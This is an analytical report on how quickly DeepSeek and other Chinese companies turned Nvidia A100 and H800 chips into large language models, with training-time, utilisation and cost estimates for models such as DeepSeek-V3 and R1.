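High-Flyer left room in its servers for NVLink bridges, small connectors that join two neighbouring cards at 600 gigabytes per second. It didn't install them at first because they cost extra and might make the cluster less stable, but it added them once it wanted to train large language models. The concern about stability was reasonable, since NVLink errors later made up 43% of the roughly 13,000 GPU errors the cluster logged in a year.

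The bridges let engineers split each layer of a model between two cards, compared with eight in Nvidia's server, which joins them all. The engineers also assigned the eight cards in a server to different copies of the model and staggered their use of the shared network card.

These changes seem to have been enough for medium-sized language models. An and colleagues timed training on a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's open language model. Going from 64 GPUs to 512 cut the time per training step from 64.1 seconds to 9.7. They report this as 91% efficiency, but the figure calculated from their times is 82%.

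The same test gives a rough estimate of utilisation. If each step covered 4,096 passages of 2,048 tokens, it processed about 8.4 million tokens. Assuming six operations per parameter per token, the 512 GPUs ran at about 42% of their peak speed. That is slightly above the 40% assumed in the earlier training-time examples, and a good result for a cluster built at half price for a different purpose.

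The hardware probably didn't rule out a large language model, even before High-Flyer added the bridges. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, which took roughly 3 × 10^23 operations. Even at 10% utilisation, 5,000 A100s could have done that many in about 23 days. High-Flyer would still have had to write software to split the model, collect the text and learn how to train at that scale. But it could have started that work in 2021, since OpenAI had already published GPT-3's basic design.

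### From ChatGPT to the first DeepSeek models

Liang told 于 that he began hiring for the language model project at the end of 2022, when ChatGPT became popular. High-Flyer announced the project in April 2023 and named it DeepSeek in May. DeepSeek became a separate company on 17 July. It released DeepSeek-Coder, a family of models for writing software, on 2 November, and DeepSeek LLM, its first general language model, on 29 November.

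*DeepSeek-Coder* (Guo, Zhu et al., 2024) describes models with 1.3 to 33 billion parameters, each trained on 2 trillion tokens. The code in the training data came from public projects created before February 2023, so the team may have started collecting it before the April announcement. After further training on instructions, the largest model beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on most of the paper's coding tests but remained behind GPT-4, which had come out almost eight months earlier. DeepSeek-Coder was quite good for a first release, but in coding it was competitive with the second tier of American models rather than the frontier.

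There is strong evidence linking DeepSeek LLM to the old A100s, though they may not have been the only chips used. An and colleagues list it among the models whose training Fire-Flyer 2 supported, and Guo and colleagues used HAI-LLM, High-Flyer's software for training language models. But Nvidia had been shipping H800s to China since early 2023, so DeepSeek may also have had some of those by November.

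Computing time explains little of the wait. Training the 33-billion-parameter model took about 4 × 10^23 operations, which 2,000 A100s could finish in 18 days at 40% utilisation. 于 mentions a common belief in China that a company needed at least 10,000 A100s to train a large model from scratch. That was far more than models of this size needed, though more chips let researchers run more experiments at once.

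### Which delay matters?

The lag depends heavily on when the clock starts:

| Starting point | Date | Months until DeepSeek-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Construction of Fire-Flyer 2 | 2021 | 22–34 |
| Latest likely date for all 10,000 A100s | Mid-2022 | 16 |
| First hiring for language models | End of 2022 | About 11 |
| Public announcement | April 2023 | 6–7 |
| DeepSeek becomes a separate company | 17 July 2023 | 3.5 |

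Counting to DeepSeek LLM instead adds about four weeks to each number.

High-Flyer's first large language model came out somewhere between 16 and 34 months after its chips arrived. Most of that lag reflects a change in what the chips were used for. By February 2022 they were installed and busy, but with other work. There is little reason to think DeepSeek-Coder would have come out much sooner if High-Flyer had owned twice as many A100s or received them a year earlier.

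Liang thought that Chinese cloud companies had also lacked a reason to build large training clusters. He told 于 that they built the infrastructure only in 2022, when self-driving car developers wanted to rent it and could pay.

The 3.5 months from DeepSeek's founding understates how long the work took. By July 2023, the team had been hiring for more than half a year, and its staff included people on loan from High-Flyer. The best measure of how quickly High-Flyer could turn working chips into a language model is the eleven months from the end of 2022, when it started trying.

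The eleven months don't include delivery and installation, which would also take a buyer of new chips time. For Fire-Flyer 2, these took at most fourteen months, from the start of 2021 to February 2022, and quite possibly much less, though that period may have covered only half the chips. A company that wanted a language model from the beginning could hire researchers and collect text while technicians installed the servers, so the two periods could overlap.

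The earlier years arguably helped High-Flyer train language models later. By 2023, it had several dozen software developers and a cluster they knew well. They had built a fast storage system and tools that interrupt jobs and resume them later. Their system for language models relies on that storage to save a half-trained model every five minutes. A new company would have had to build or buy all this, and learn to find faulty chips among thousands, before it could reliably complete a long training run.

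But much of this experience was about running a computer, and some of it came from solving problems High-Flyer had created by buying cheap servers. A lab with Nvidia's standard servers would have had much less need for HFReduce. Forecasting share prices and the weather also teaches a team little about preparing 2 trillion tokens of text. Liang said most of the core technical jobs went to new graduates or people one or two years out of university. He also expected large companies and start-ups to have their own language models by 2024, because the methods were public.

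High-Flyer's head start probably saved it several months, so a company that has never run a large cluster would probably need more than eleven months. It is much less likely that the team needed two years of other work first. The early purchase mattered mainly because it gave DeepSeek about 10,000 A100s when Nvidia could no longer sell them to China. An export official looking at the order in 2021 would have seen a hedge fund with no large language models and no announced plans to build one.

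## How did DeepSeek get from H800s to V3, and where did the months go?

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, fourteen months after Nvidia's last legal shipments of H800s to China and twenty-one months after Nvidia announced the chip. The main training run took about 54 days. DeepSeek spent most of the remaining time designing the model, testing the design on smaller models, and writing software to train it quickly on a fairly small cluster.

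### From the first H800s to V3

DeepSeek's H800s have no published delivery date, so the time from delivery to V3 can only be estimated from when the chip was on sale. V3 came out 646 days after Nvidia announced the H800 and 430 days after sales stopped, which gives the upper and lower limits.

| Date | Event | Months after the last legal H800 sales |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March 2023 | Nvidia announces the H800 | −7 |
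| 23 October 2023 | Sales to China stop | 0 |
| 2 November 2023 | DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-Coder | Less than 1 |
| January 2024 | DeepSeek publishes its expert design | 2–3 |
| May 2024 | DeepSeek releases V2 | 6–7 |
| July 2024 | Latest text in V3's pre-training data | 8–9 |
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3 | 14 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | 15 |

DeepSeek had some H800s running long before V3. Guo and colleagues used clusters of both A100s and H800s for their work on DeepSeek-Coder, so the first-model lag for DeepSeek's H800s was probably under eight months. Their paper came out two months after the models and doesn't separate the work done on each chip, so the H800s may have contributed only to later experiments. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, January 2024) also describes a working H800 cluster. Even if Nvidia shipped those chips on the last legal day,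 DeepSeek had them installed within about three months, so installation can't account for much of the lag.

The cluster for V3 had 2,048 H800s. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek designed a network that could connect up to 16,384, but "policy and regulatory constraints" limited it to just over two thousand. This suggests that DeepSeek still wanted more chips when the ban arrived. If so, some of its H800s may well have come late in the sales window, which would put the lag nearer fourteen months than twenty-one.

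Whether V3 was a frontier model depends on which models it is compared with. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, V3 scored 59.1%, according to DeepSeek's results in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024 scored 49.9% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024 scored 65.0%. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, was well ahead at 75.7%. V3 was therefore close to the best models that answered directly, and in that sense DeepSeek took fourteen to twenty-one months to get from H800s to a near-frontier model.

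### The 54-day training run

V3 has 671 billion parameters, but its mixture-of-experts design uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens and reported in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that each trillion took 180,000 GPU-hours. The length of the run follows from those figures:

14.8 × 180,000 = 2.664 million GPU-hours

2.664 million / 2,048 chips = 1,301 hours, or about 54 days

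The rule of six operations per parameter per token gives the size of the calculation:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = about 3.3 × 10^24 operations

The chips averaged about 343 trillion operations per second each over 2.664 million GPU-hours. The H800's 16-bit peak is 989 trillion, so utilisation was about 35%.

Zhao and colleagues, who work at DeepSeek, measured 385 trillion operations per second, or 39%. The difference comes from attention, the part of a language model that compares each token with earlier ones. The rule of thumb ignores these comparisons and gives 222 billion operations per token, while Zhao and colleagues count about 250 billion. Using their number with the same GPU-hours gives 386 trillion per second, almost exactly what they measured. (They also report 44%, which includes attention calculations that the model doesn't need.)

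Both percentages overstate how busy the chips were, because DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which an H800 can process twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The measured speed is about 20% of the 8-bit peak.

The close match also suggests that the published GPU-hours are based on a steady speed throughout. In Zhao and colleagues' test, the cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens would take 54 days without stoppages. The real run probably took slightly longer. DeepSeek reported finishing in less than two months and never having to return to an earlier copy of the model, so stoppages probably added days rather than weeks.

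Pre-training therefore took up about 13% of the lag counted from the last legal sales, or 8% counted from the H800's announcement. With 10,000 H800s at the same utilisation, DeepSeek could have finished in 11 days, which would have shortened the lag by only six weeks. The run would probably have taken longer in practice. Its roughly 235,000 steps took about 20 seconds each, and the larger cluster would have had to complete each one in 4 seconds, with each chip having less to calculate between exchanges of data.

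The run probably took place in the second half of 2024. V3's pre-training text goes up to July 2024, and DeepSeek tested the pre-trained model on programming problems dated up to 1 November. About five months passed between the end of July and V3's release, which left around three months outside the run for preparing the last of the data, post-training and testing. By the end of July, more than nine months had passed since the last legal sales.

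### What DeepSeek tested in V2

Much of that earlier time went into DeepSeek-V2, which had 236 billion parameters and used 21 billion per token. V2 was both a product and a large-scale test of the two main parts of V3's design, the expert layers and the attention mechanism.

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of networks called experts. A router scores how well each expert suits a token and sends the token to the experts with the highest scores. Earlier designs typically had 8 or 16 large experts and used one or two for each token. Dai and colleagues thought that with so few experts, each had to learn too many unrelated things, and that several wasted space learning the same common knowledge.

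To solve this, they cut the experts into smaller pieces and used more of them at a time. Choosing 2 experts from 16 allows 120 combinations. Cutting each expert into four and choosing 8 from 64 allows about 4.4 billion, with the same amount of arithmetic. They also made some experts process every token, so the others would not all have to learn the common material.

Dai and colleagues first tried this design with 2 billion parameters and then with 16 billion. The 16-billion-parameter model performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, using about 40% of the computation. A preliminary version with 145 billion parameters matched DeepSeek's ordinary 67-billion-parameter model with 28.5% of the computation. If that result held for V3, the design helped DeepSeek more than tripling its number of chips would have.

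V2 also introduced multi-head latent attention. When a language model writes an answer, it stores numbers called keys and values for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. In long conversations, these can fill a chip's memory. DeepSeek's method compresses the keys and values into a much shorter list and stores only that. V3 stores 576 two-byte numbers per token in each of its 61 layers, or about 70 kilobytes per token. Standard attention with the same number and size of heads would need 32,768 numbers per layer, about 57 times as many.

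Latent attention mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run, because each conversation takes up less memory, so each chip can serve more users. It does much less to shorten pre-training.

Between V2 and V3, DeepSeek made an important change to how it spreads work across the model's experts. Without some correction, a router may keep sending text to the same few experts. The others then learn very little, and the chips that hold them sit idle. The usual remedy is an auxiliary loss, a training penalty for uneven use of the experts. But the penalty also interferes with learning to predict text, and a large one makes the model worse.

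*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), published in August, proposed an alternative. The router adds an adjustable number, the bias, to each expert's score:

score for choosing an expert = how well it suits the token + its bias

After every training step, the software slightly lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. The bias affects which experts the router chooses but not how much weight the model gives their answers, so it interferes less with learning. The researchers tested the method on models with up to 3 billion parameters, and DeepSeek then used it for V3, keeping a very small penalty as a safeguard. In most layers, V3 chooses eight of 256 such experts for each token and also has one expert that processes every token.

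DeepSeek generally worked this way. According to Zhao and colleagues, the team tested each technique extensively on small models, made brief adjustments on large ones, and then combined everything in a single full run. This saves computing, because a team can rule out most bad ideas on small models, but it takes calendar time, because the team has to wait for the small-scale results before it can properly test a change at large scale.

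The publication dates probably make the process look more orderly than it was. Researchers often finish work months before they publish it, and different teams at DeepSeek could work on attention, data and training software at the same time.

### Making the H800s train faster

DeepSeek also had to write software that could train a 671-billion-parameter model on 2,048 chips in a reasonable time. Three pieces of this work mattered most.

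The first was training with 8-bit numbers, in the FP8 format. An 8-bit number takes half the memory of a 16-bit one, and in theory an H800 multiplies them at twice the speed. But eight bits can represent only 256 values. Engineers normally multiply a whole table of numbers by one scaling factor so that the largest fits the available range. A single unusually large number can then push the others so close to zero that they lose most of their detail.

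DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scaling factor, so that an outlier could reduce precision only within its own group. It used groups of 128 for the values passing through the model and blocks of 128 by 128 for the parameters.

The H800 itself caused a second problem with FP8. Training adds up thousands of products at a time, and the chip's fast arithmetic units keep only about 14 bits of precision in the running total. In one DeepSeek test with 4,096 products per sum, the error reached almost 2%. DeepSeek's code therefore moved the total to more precise units after every 128 products.

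The team tested 8-bit training on two models about the size of V2 and its smaller version, V2-Lite, using about 1 trillion tokens for each. Their training error stayed within 0.25% of the error of matching models trained with 16-bit numbers. At V3's speed, the larger trial would have taken the whole cluster just over two days and its 16-bit comparison up to twice as long, or about a week at most for both. Inventing the method and finding the precision problem probably took much longer.

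The chips also had to exchange a lot of data. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so most tokens had to travel to experts on other servers, and the results had to travel back. With ordinary scheduling, these transfers would have taken about as long as the calculations.

DeepSeek's answer was a schedule called DualPipe. Engineers often divide a large model's layers among groups of chips, called stages, and pass each batch of text from one stage to the next. V3's training used 16 stages. Some stages sit idle at the start and end of each training step, when there aren't enough batches in progress to keep them all busy. DualPipe reduces this idle time by sending batches in from both ends. It also pairs batches travelling in opposite directions, so that a chip can calculate for one while sending or receiving data for the other.

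DualPipe requires two copies of the model's parameters. It also left some gaps, which Zhao and colleagues measured at about 2 seconds in each 20-second step.

Finally, DeepSeek wrote its own code for moving tokens between servers. Each H800 could send data to other servers at 50 gigabytes per second over a network called InfiniBand. Inside a server, NVLink connected the chips at about 160 gigabytes per second in practice. (The H800's official figure of 400 counts both directions, and real traffic never quite reaches the limit.) When a token needed several experts in the same server, DeepSeek's code sent it there once over the slower InfiniBand, and NVLink then carried copies to the right chips. The router also chose each token's experts from at most four servers, which limited InfiniBand traffic.

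This code occupied 20 of the 132 processor blocks on each H800, or 15%, so those blocks couldn't help with the calculations. Zhao and colleagues ask chip makers to put such work on separate hardware.

By a rough estimate, the run could have lasted around 160 days instead of 54 without FP8 and overlapping transfers. The calculations would have taken up to twice as long without FP8, and the transfers could have added as many as 54 more days if they had not overlapped with the calculations. Pre-training took up such a small share of the lag partly because engineers had spent months making it fast.

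With 10,000 H800s, about five times as many as it had, DeepSeek could in theory have finished the unimproved 160-day run in about 33 days. It could have skipped FP8 and DualPipe and still finished sooner than it did. The shortage of chips may therefore have delayed V3 by more than the six weeks from the simple calculation, because it made months of engineering worthwhile. DeepSeek hasn't published when its engineers started each part or how many people worked on it, so it's impossible to tell how many months the engineering took.

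### Did the H800's slow links force these changes?

The H800's limits are not a convincing explanation for most of V3's techniques, although people often describe the model as a clever response to the chip. Zhao and colleagues encourage this view by presenting several of their choices as answers to the H800's slower NVLink.

| Technique | What it mainly saves | Would a lab with H100s want it? |
|---|---|---|
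| Latent attention | Memory when the model answers users | Yes |
| Many small experts | Arithmetic | Yes |
| Balancing experts with a bias | Quality lost to the usual penalty | Yes |
| 8-bit training | Arithmetic time and memory | Yes |
| DualPipe | Time spent waiting for data | Yes, if it spreads experts across servers |
| At most four servers per token | Traffic between servers | Yes |
| Not splitting layers within a server | NVLink traffic | Much less |

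The H800 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, so every technique that saves arithmetic is equally useful on both. The precision problem with FP8 affects the whole generation of Nvidia chips, including the H100.

DualPipe deals mainly with traffic between servers, which travels over InfiniBand rather than NVLink. Each H800 in DeepSeek's cluster had its own 400-gigabit InfiniBand card. Zhao and colleagues say DeepSeek used eight cards per server to compensate for the H800's slower NVLink. That may have been a reason, but this number of cards was not unusual, since Nvidia's standard A100 server already had nine network cards for eight chips. An H100 cluster with the same InfiniBand cards would have had the same difficulty moving tokens between servers.

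The four-server limit would arguably have been even more useful with H100s, because it takes advantage of NVLink being faster than InfiniBand, and that gap is larger on the H100.

The H800's NVLink wasn't the tightest limit in DeepSeek's system. By DeepSeek's calculation, it was fast enough to deliver each token to an average of 3.2 experts in each of four servers, or about 13 in total, without slowing the transfers down. V3 uses only eight, so a faster NVLink would have made little difference to this part of the work.

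The slow NVLink most clearly affected how DeepSeek divided up the model. Many labs use tensor parallelism, in which the chips in a server share the work of each layer and exchange partial results throughout. These exchanges take too long on an H800, so Zhao and colleagues avoided the method during training. They then had to fit the model into memory in other ways, such as by discarding some intermediate results and recalculating them when needed. This took extra work, though saving memory is useful on any chip.

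So the limited number of H800s probably shaped V3 more than their slower links did. A company with 2,048 chips and room in its network for 16,384 has a strong reason to reduce the computation used in training. A lab with 16,384 H100s would also save money with the same methods, but it wouldn't need to apply them as thoroughly.

### What did Nvidia's engineers contribute?

Nvidia may have helped DeepSeek with some of this work. On 28 January 2026, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the Commerce Secretary about documents the committee had obtained from Nvidia. According to his letter, Nvidia's staff gave DeepSeek "extensive technical support" that led to major gains in training efficiency (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). The Standard reported that the documents cover Nvidia's activities in 2024. The help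 could therefore have come while DeepSeek was developing V3.

The letter gives two quotations as evidence for the efficiency gains. One attributes them to an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware", and the other, from internal Nvidia reporting, says V3 "requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training". Both appear word for word in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, where DeepSeek describes its own work, so an Nvidia employee could have copied them after V3 came out. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) credits the first phrase to Nvidia, which makes it sound much more like an admission than it is.

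The committee's letter doesn't name any software that Nvidia's engineers wrote, any problem they solved or the month they did it. The committee has presumably seen more than it quoted, and it would be surprising if Nvidia hadn't helped a customer with thousands of its chips. But the letter describes the help as the standard support that Nvidia would give a legitimate commercial customer, which is somewhat at odds with the claim that this support "enabled DeepSeek to achieve 'frontier' AI performance".

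DeepSeek says in its report that its own engineers built the training software "from the ground up". DeepSeek was already using that software, HAI-LLM, for its first models in 2023. Nvidia's help may have saved some time on the low-level code for the H800, because Nvidia's staff know the hardware best. There isn't enough public evidence to say whether it saved days or months.

In its published reply, Nvidia responded to a different accusation in the letter, that the Chinese military later used DeepSeek's models. The company said China has more than enough domestic chips for its military, and that it would make no sense for the military to depend on American technology. In the statement as The Standard quoted it, Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied that its engineers helped train V3. DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment.

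### What the $5.576 million leaves out

V3 became famous partly because DeepSeek put its training cost at only $5.576 million. The figure comes from multiplying GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
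| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek said the total excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data, so it doesn't cover V2 or the FP8 trials. It also excludes salaries and the cost of collecting data.

The figure is also not what DeepSeek would have paid for its hardware. At $25,000–35,000 each, 2,048 H800s would cost about $51–72 million. Zhao and colleagues put the cost of their type of network at about $4,390 per chip, which adds about $9 million. The servers, the building and the electricity would be extra.

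If all 2,048 H800s had run continuously from the last legal sales until V3's release, they would have supplied about 21 million GPU-hours. V3's official training used 13% of that. The cluster may have been incomplete at first, and some chips were surely serving users or awaiting repairs. Still, DeepSeek probably had several times as much computing for experiments and earlier models as it used on the final run.

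At $2 per hour, 21 million GPU-hours would cost about $42 million. That is a more sensible upper estimate of the cost of the computing behind V3 on this cluster, though it excludes computing on the company's A100s.

The 5,000 GPU-hours for post-training are an especially misleading measure of time. The whole cluster could have done that much computing in about two and a half hours, but collecting and checking the examples for this stage takes people far longer. DeepSeek also used answers from a model in its R1 series to teach V3 to reason, and V3's total doesn't include the computing that went into that model.

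### R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 (*LLM & HPC*, 2025). R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. It came out 25 days after V3, but DeepSeek must have started on it before V3's release, since V3's post-training drew on an R1 model.

DeepSeek built R1 from the pre-trained version of V3, so it did not need a second run on trillions of tokens. It first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by trial and error. For each question, mostly in mathematics, programming or logic, the model wrote 16 answers. The training software rewarded answers that were correct and in the right format, then adjusted the model towards those that scored above the group's average. R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek then trained R1 with a similar method, but added worked examples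 because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero and R1 were each trained on 512 H800s, in 64 servers of eight. R1-Zero took about 198 hours and R1 about 80. Creating examples took another 5,000 GPU-hours, bringing the total to 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same $2 per GPU-hour.

Press accounts of these numbers differ. A Reuters story that CTV News published in September 2025, when the journal Nature printed the R1 paper, gave the correct chip count and cost but reported that R1 trained for "a total of 80 hours". Eighty hours on 512 chips would cost only $82,000. Most of the missing time is the 198 hours spent training R1-Zero. The story also compared R1's $294,000 with the more than $100 million that OpenAI's Sam Altman had mentioned for training a foundation model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek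 AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explains more clearly that R1's cost came on top of about $6 million for the base model.

Guo and colleagues and Dai and colleagues had both described DeepSeek's A100 clusters in January 2024, although Reuters also called the supplement to the Nature paper the company's first acknowledgement that it owned A100s. The supplement revealed for the first time how DeepSeek had used them for R1. Researchers first tried the method on A100s with a smaller model of 30 billion parameters, and moved to the H800s once the results looked promising.

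The two main R1 training runs together took less than twelve days of computing, on a quarter as many chips as DeepSeek had used for V3. In DeepSeek's tests, R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, about four points behind o1, and 79.8% on AIME, where o1 scored 79.2%. R1's near-frontier lag was fifteen to twenty-two months, and DeepSeek had spent nearly all of that time getting to V3.

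## How fast were the other Chinese companies?

Two other Chinese companies, Alibaba and the start-up 01.AI, had a model close to the best available by the end of 2024, and arguably Tencent did too. They took between 11 and 20 months, measured in the same way as DeepSeek-V3, which took 14 to 21. Every company whose first model can be dated released it within about eight months of getting new chips, although those models were usually well behind the American leaders.

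### The lags side by side

The table below covers seven companies. Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent are the large internet companies that placed the biggest chip orders. 01.AI and Baichuan are start-ups founded in 2023, and Zhipu is an older start-up that works closely with Tsinghua University in Beijing.

"Near-frontier" means roughly level with OpenAI's May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was four to six months old when these models came out. "Inferred" marks a cell that depends on an assumption, "undisclosed" marks something the company left out of its account, and "unclear" marks a gap in the evidence. Except for Zhipu's 100 days, the lags are differences between calendar months, so they can be off by almost a month.

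| Company | Chip | Earliest evidence of use | First model | First-model lag (months) | First near-frontier model | Near-frontier lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | A100 | April 2022 | GLM-130B, August 2022 | 3 (100 days) | Unclear | Unclear |
| Baichuan | A800 | April 2023 (inferred) | Baichuan 1, before September 2023 | Under 5 (inferred) | Unclear | Unclear |
| 01.AI | H800, reportedly also H100 | 2023 (month undisclosed) | Yi-34B, November 2023 | Up to 8 (inferred) | Yi-Lightning, October 2024 | 12–19 (inferred) |
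| Alibaba | H800 (inferred) | March 2023 | Qwen, by September 2023 | Up to 6 (inferred) | Qwen2.5, September 2024 | 11–18 (inferred) |
| Tencent | H800 (inferred) | March 2023 | Hunyuan, September 2023 | Up to 6 (inferred) | Hunyuan-Large, November 2024 | 13–20 (inferred) |
| Baidu | H800 (inferred) | March 2023 | ERNIE 4.0, October 2023, at the latest | Up to 7 (inferred) | Unclear | Unclear |
| ByteDance | A100 or A800 (undisclosed which) | September 2023 | Undisclosed | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

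The near-frontier lags are measured from the same two dates as DeepSeek's, October 2023 for the lower end and March 2023 for the upper. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were already using the H800 in March. The first-model lags are given as "up to" because the training chips may have arrived later than the first ones.

The link between chip and model is only an inference for Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three also bought older Nvidia chips, so some of their models may have been trained on hardware that had been running for a year or more. In that case the true lag would be longer than the table shows.

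### Zhipu's 100 days

The most exact dates come from before the rush, in *GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022). A team from Tsinghua and Zhipu trained a Chinese and English model with 130 billion parameters. On 26 April 2022, Zhipu gave the team access to 96 servers with eight A100s each. The team spent about a week testing, trained the model from 6 May to 3 July, and announced it on 4 August, 100 days after getting the chips.

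The model's training run took 58 days, roughly in line with the usual formula. Training on 400 billion tokens takes about 3.1 × 10^23 operations, which 768 A100s could do in 46 days at the team's reported utilisation of 32.5%. Hardware failures stopped the run many times and probably account for most of the other twelve days.

But the team had been working on the model since December 2021, and made its first attempts in January on a few donated GPUs. More than 30 preliminary trials failed. Typically, the corrections that the software makes to the model after each step suddenly became very large, and the model's error jumped and didn't recover. Zeng and colleagues traced many of these failures to the layer that turns tokens into numbers, and fixed most of them by shrinking that layer's corrections to a tenth of their size.

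The team's software also didn't properly save its place in the training text, so a run couldn't resume correctly after a crash. In another trial, different parts of the model received mismatched text and answers, and the team lost a week before noticing. Because the team didn't yet have enough Nvidia chips, it spent part of the spring adapting its code to Chinese ones, including Huawei's Ascend 910.

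GLM-130B took eight months from the first idea. The 100 days are therefore a good estimate for a team that has already made its mistakes on someone else's computer, but too short for other teams.

GLM-130B was a strong first model but was not near the frontier. It beat GPT-3 on many tests, but GPT-3 was two years old. Google's PaLM, released a few months before GLM-130B with four times as many parameters, beat GLM-130B on 21 of the 24 tasks in one set of tests when each model was given one worked example.

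### The start-ups of 2023

The start-ups' lags are easier to interpret because a company founded in 2023 or later can't have left its chips idle for years, as a large company might have.

Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist, began assembling a team for 01.AI in March 2023. The company started operating in June and released its first model, Yi-34B, in early November. According to The Edge Singapore's *AI pioneer Kai-Fu Lee builds US$1 bil startup in eight months*, 01.AI borrowed from Lee's investment firm to buy chips that year. Lee said the company had "overspent our original bank account". He told Bloomberg that the company had enough chips for about 18 months (Nunwick, 2023, *Signal*).

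Training took little of the time between March and November. Yi-34B has 34 billion parameters and trained on 3.1 trillion tokens, which is about 6.3 × 10^23 operations. At the 35% utilisation that DeepSeek achieved for V3, 2,000 H800s could finish in eleven days. 01.AI's own paper, *Yi* (2024), attributes the model's performance mainly to the work on the data. The team filtered its web text for quality in several rounds and removed duplicates. For post-training it wrote fewer than 10,000 example conversations, and its engineers checked every one.

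01.AI also avoided much of the trouble Zhipu had had a year earlier, when Zeng and colleagues found very little public information about how anyone had trained a model as large as theirs. By 2023 a new team could copy a design that was known to train reliably. 01.AI built its model on the code of Meta's Llama and changed the design only slightly.

The result was about as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT:

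| Test | GPT-3.5 | Yi-34B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.1 | 76.3 | 83.0 |
| Mathematics | 35.6 | 40.8 | 66.1 |
| Programming | 54.8 | 32.1 | 65.3 |
| Chatbot Arena score | 1117 | 1110 | 1243 |

Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its scores in the table are for the chat version of Yi-34B and the Turbo versions of the two OpenAI models. A gap of 133 points means people would prefer GPT-4 Turbo's answer about 68% of the time.

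01.AI took almost another year to get close to the frontier. In May 2024 it introduced a larger model, Yi-Large, which scored 43.8% on the science test GPQA in 01.AI's own comparison. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released the same month, scored 51.9%. Yi-Lightning followed in October and scored 50.9%. It entered Chatbot Arena in sixth place with 1287 points, two more than the May version of GPT-4o, according to the *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024).

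Yi-Lightning can fairly be described as level with a five-month-old OpenAI model. Its two-point lead amounts to winning 50.3% of the votes, and it was seven points behind GPT-4o on a programming test. 01.AI says that it paid more attention to what people liked than to test scores. That probably explains some of the difference, but votes also reward a pleasant style.

01.AI is not a clean test of the H800. Rai (2024), in *China is still waiting for its ‘ChatGPT moment’*, reported that Alibaba, an investor in the company, supplied it with H100s, which it supplemented with H800s. Lee said the H100s had come into China legally, which is puzzling because the H100 was never legally on sale there. He may have been using the better-known name for both chips, or there may have been an exception he didn't explain. The two chips are equally fast at arithmetic, so the difference shouldn't affect the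 lag much.

Baichuan moved even faster to its first model, although its chips have no published delivery date. The company started in April 2023 and had released one generation of models before *Baichuan 2* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) described the second in September. Baichuan trained the second generation on 1,024 A800s at more than 180 trillion operations per second per chip, a utilisation of about 58%.

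These models were small. The larger has 13 billion parameters, and the team trained both on 2.6 trillion tokens. At the reported speed, the smaller model would have taken about a week and the larger about 13 days. The team first trained a series of models with 10 million to 3 billion parameters to predict how well the full-size ones would turn out. The largest of these would have taken the cluster a little over a day.

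Baichuan's lag of under five months mostly shows how little a first model requires. It doesn't indicate that the company could have caught up with the frontier that quickly, because its larger model scored 59% on MMLU, compared with 69% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 84% for GPT-4. At $10,000–15,000 each, 1,024 A800s would have cost about $10–15 million, and a company that rented them could have started with far less money.

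### Tencent

Tencent was the first Chinese company to open a cluster of H800s, according to The Decoder's *Tencent Cloud launches Chinese language model service*. It announced the cluster on 14 April 2023, less than four weeks after Nvidia announced the chip. Tencent said the cluster could train its Hunyuan language model in four days instead of eleven on the same data (Lv, 2023, *Tencent Debuts Pepped-Up Computing Cluster to Help With AI Push*).

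Tencent had a model called Hunyuan before it had H800s, or at least before it had a full cluster of them. Tencent said the cluster had four times the computing performance of its previous generation, but training was only 2.75 times as fast. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many chips each cluster had.

Outside customers had to wait longer. Tencent Cloud's *Release Notes* list A800 clusters as available for testing in April 2023 and H800 clusters in August. Tencent may have needed the four months to turn a working cluster into a service it could sell, but it may also have wanted the first H800s for itself.

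In September, about five months after announcing the cluster, Tencent opened a new Hunyuan model to businesses. Tencent said that the model had more than 100 billion parameters and had trained on more than 2 trillion tokens, but did not say which chips it had used. Tencent could probably have trained a model of this size on either H800s or A800s. If every token passed through the whole network, training took at least 1.2 × 10^24 operations, or about 20 days on 2,000 H800s at 35% utilisation and 28 days on 4,000 A800s at 40%.

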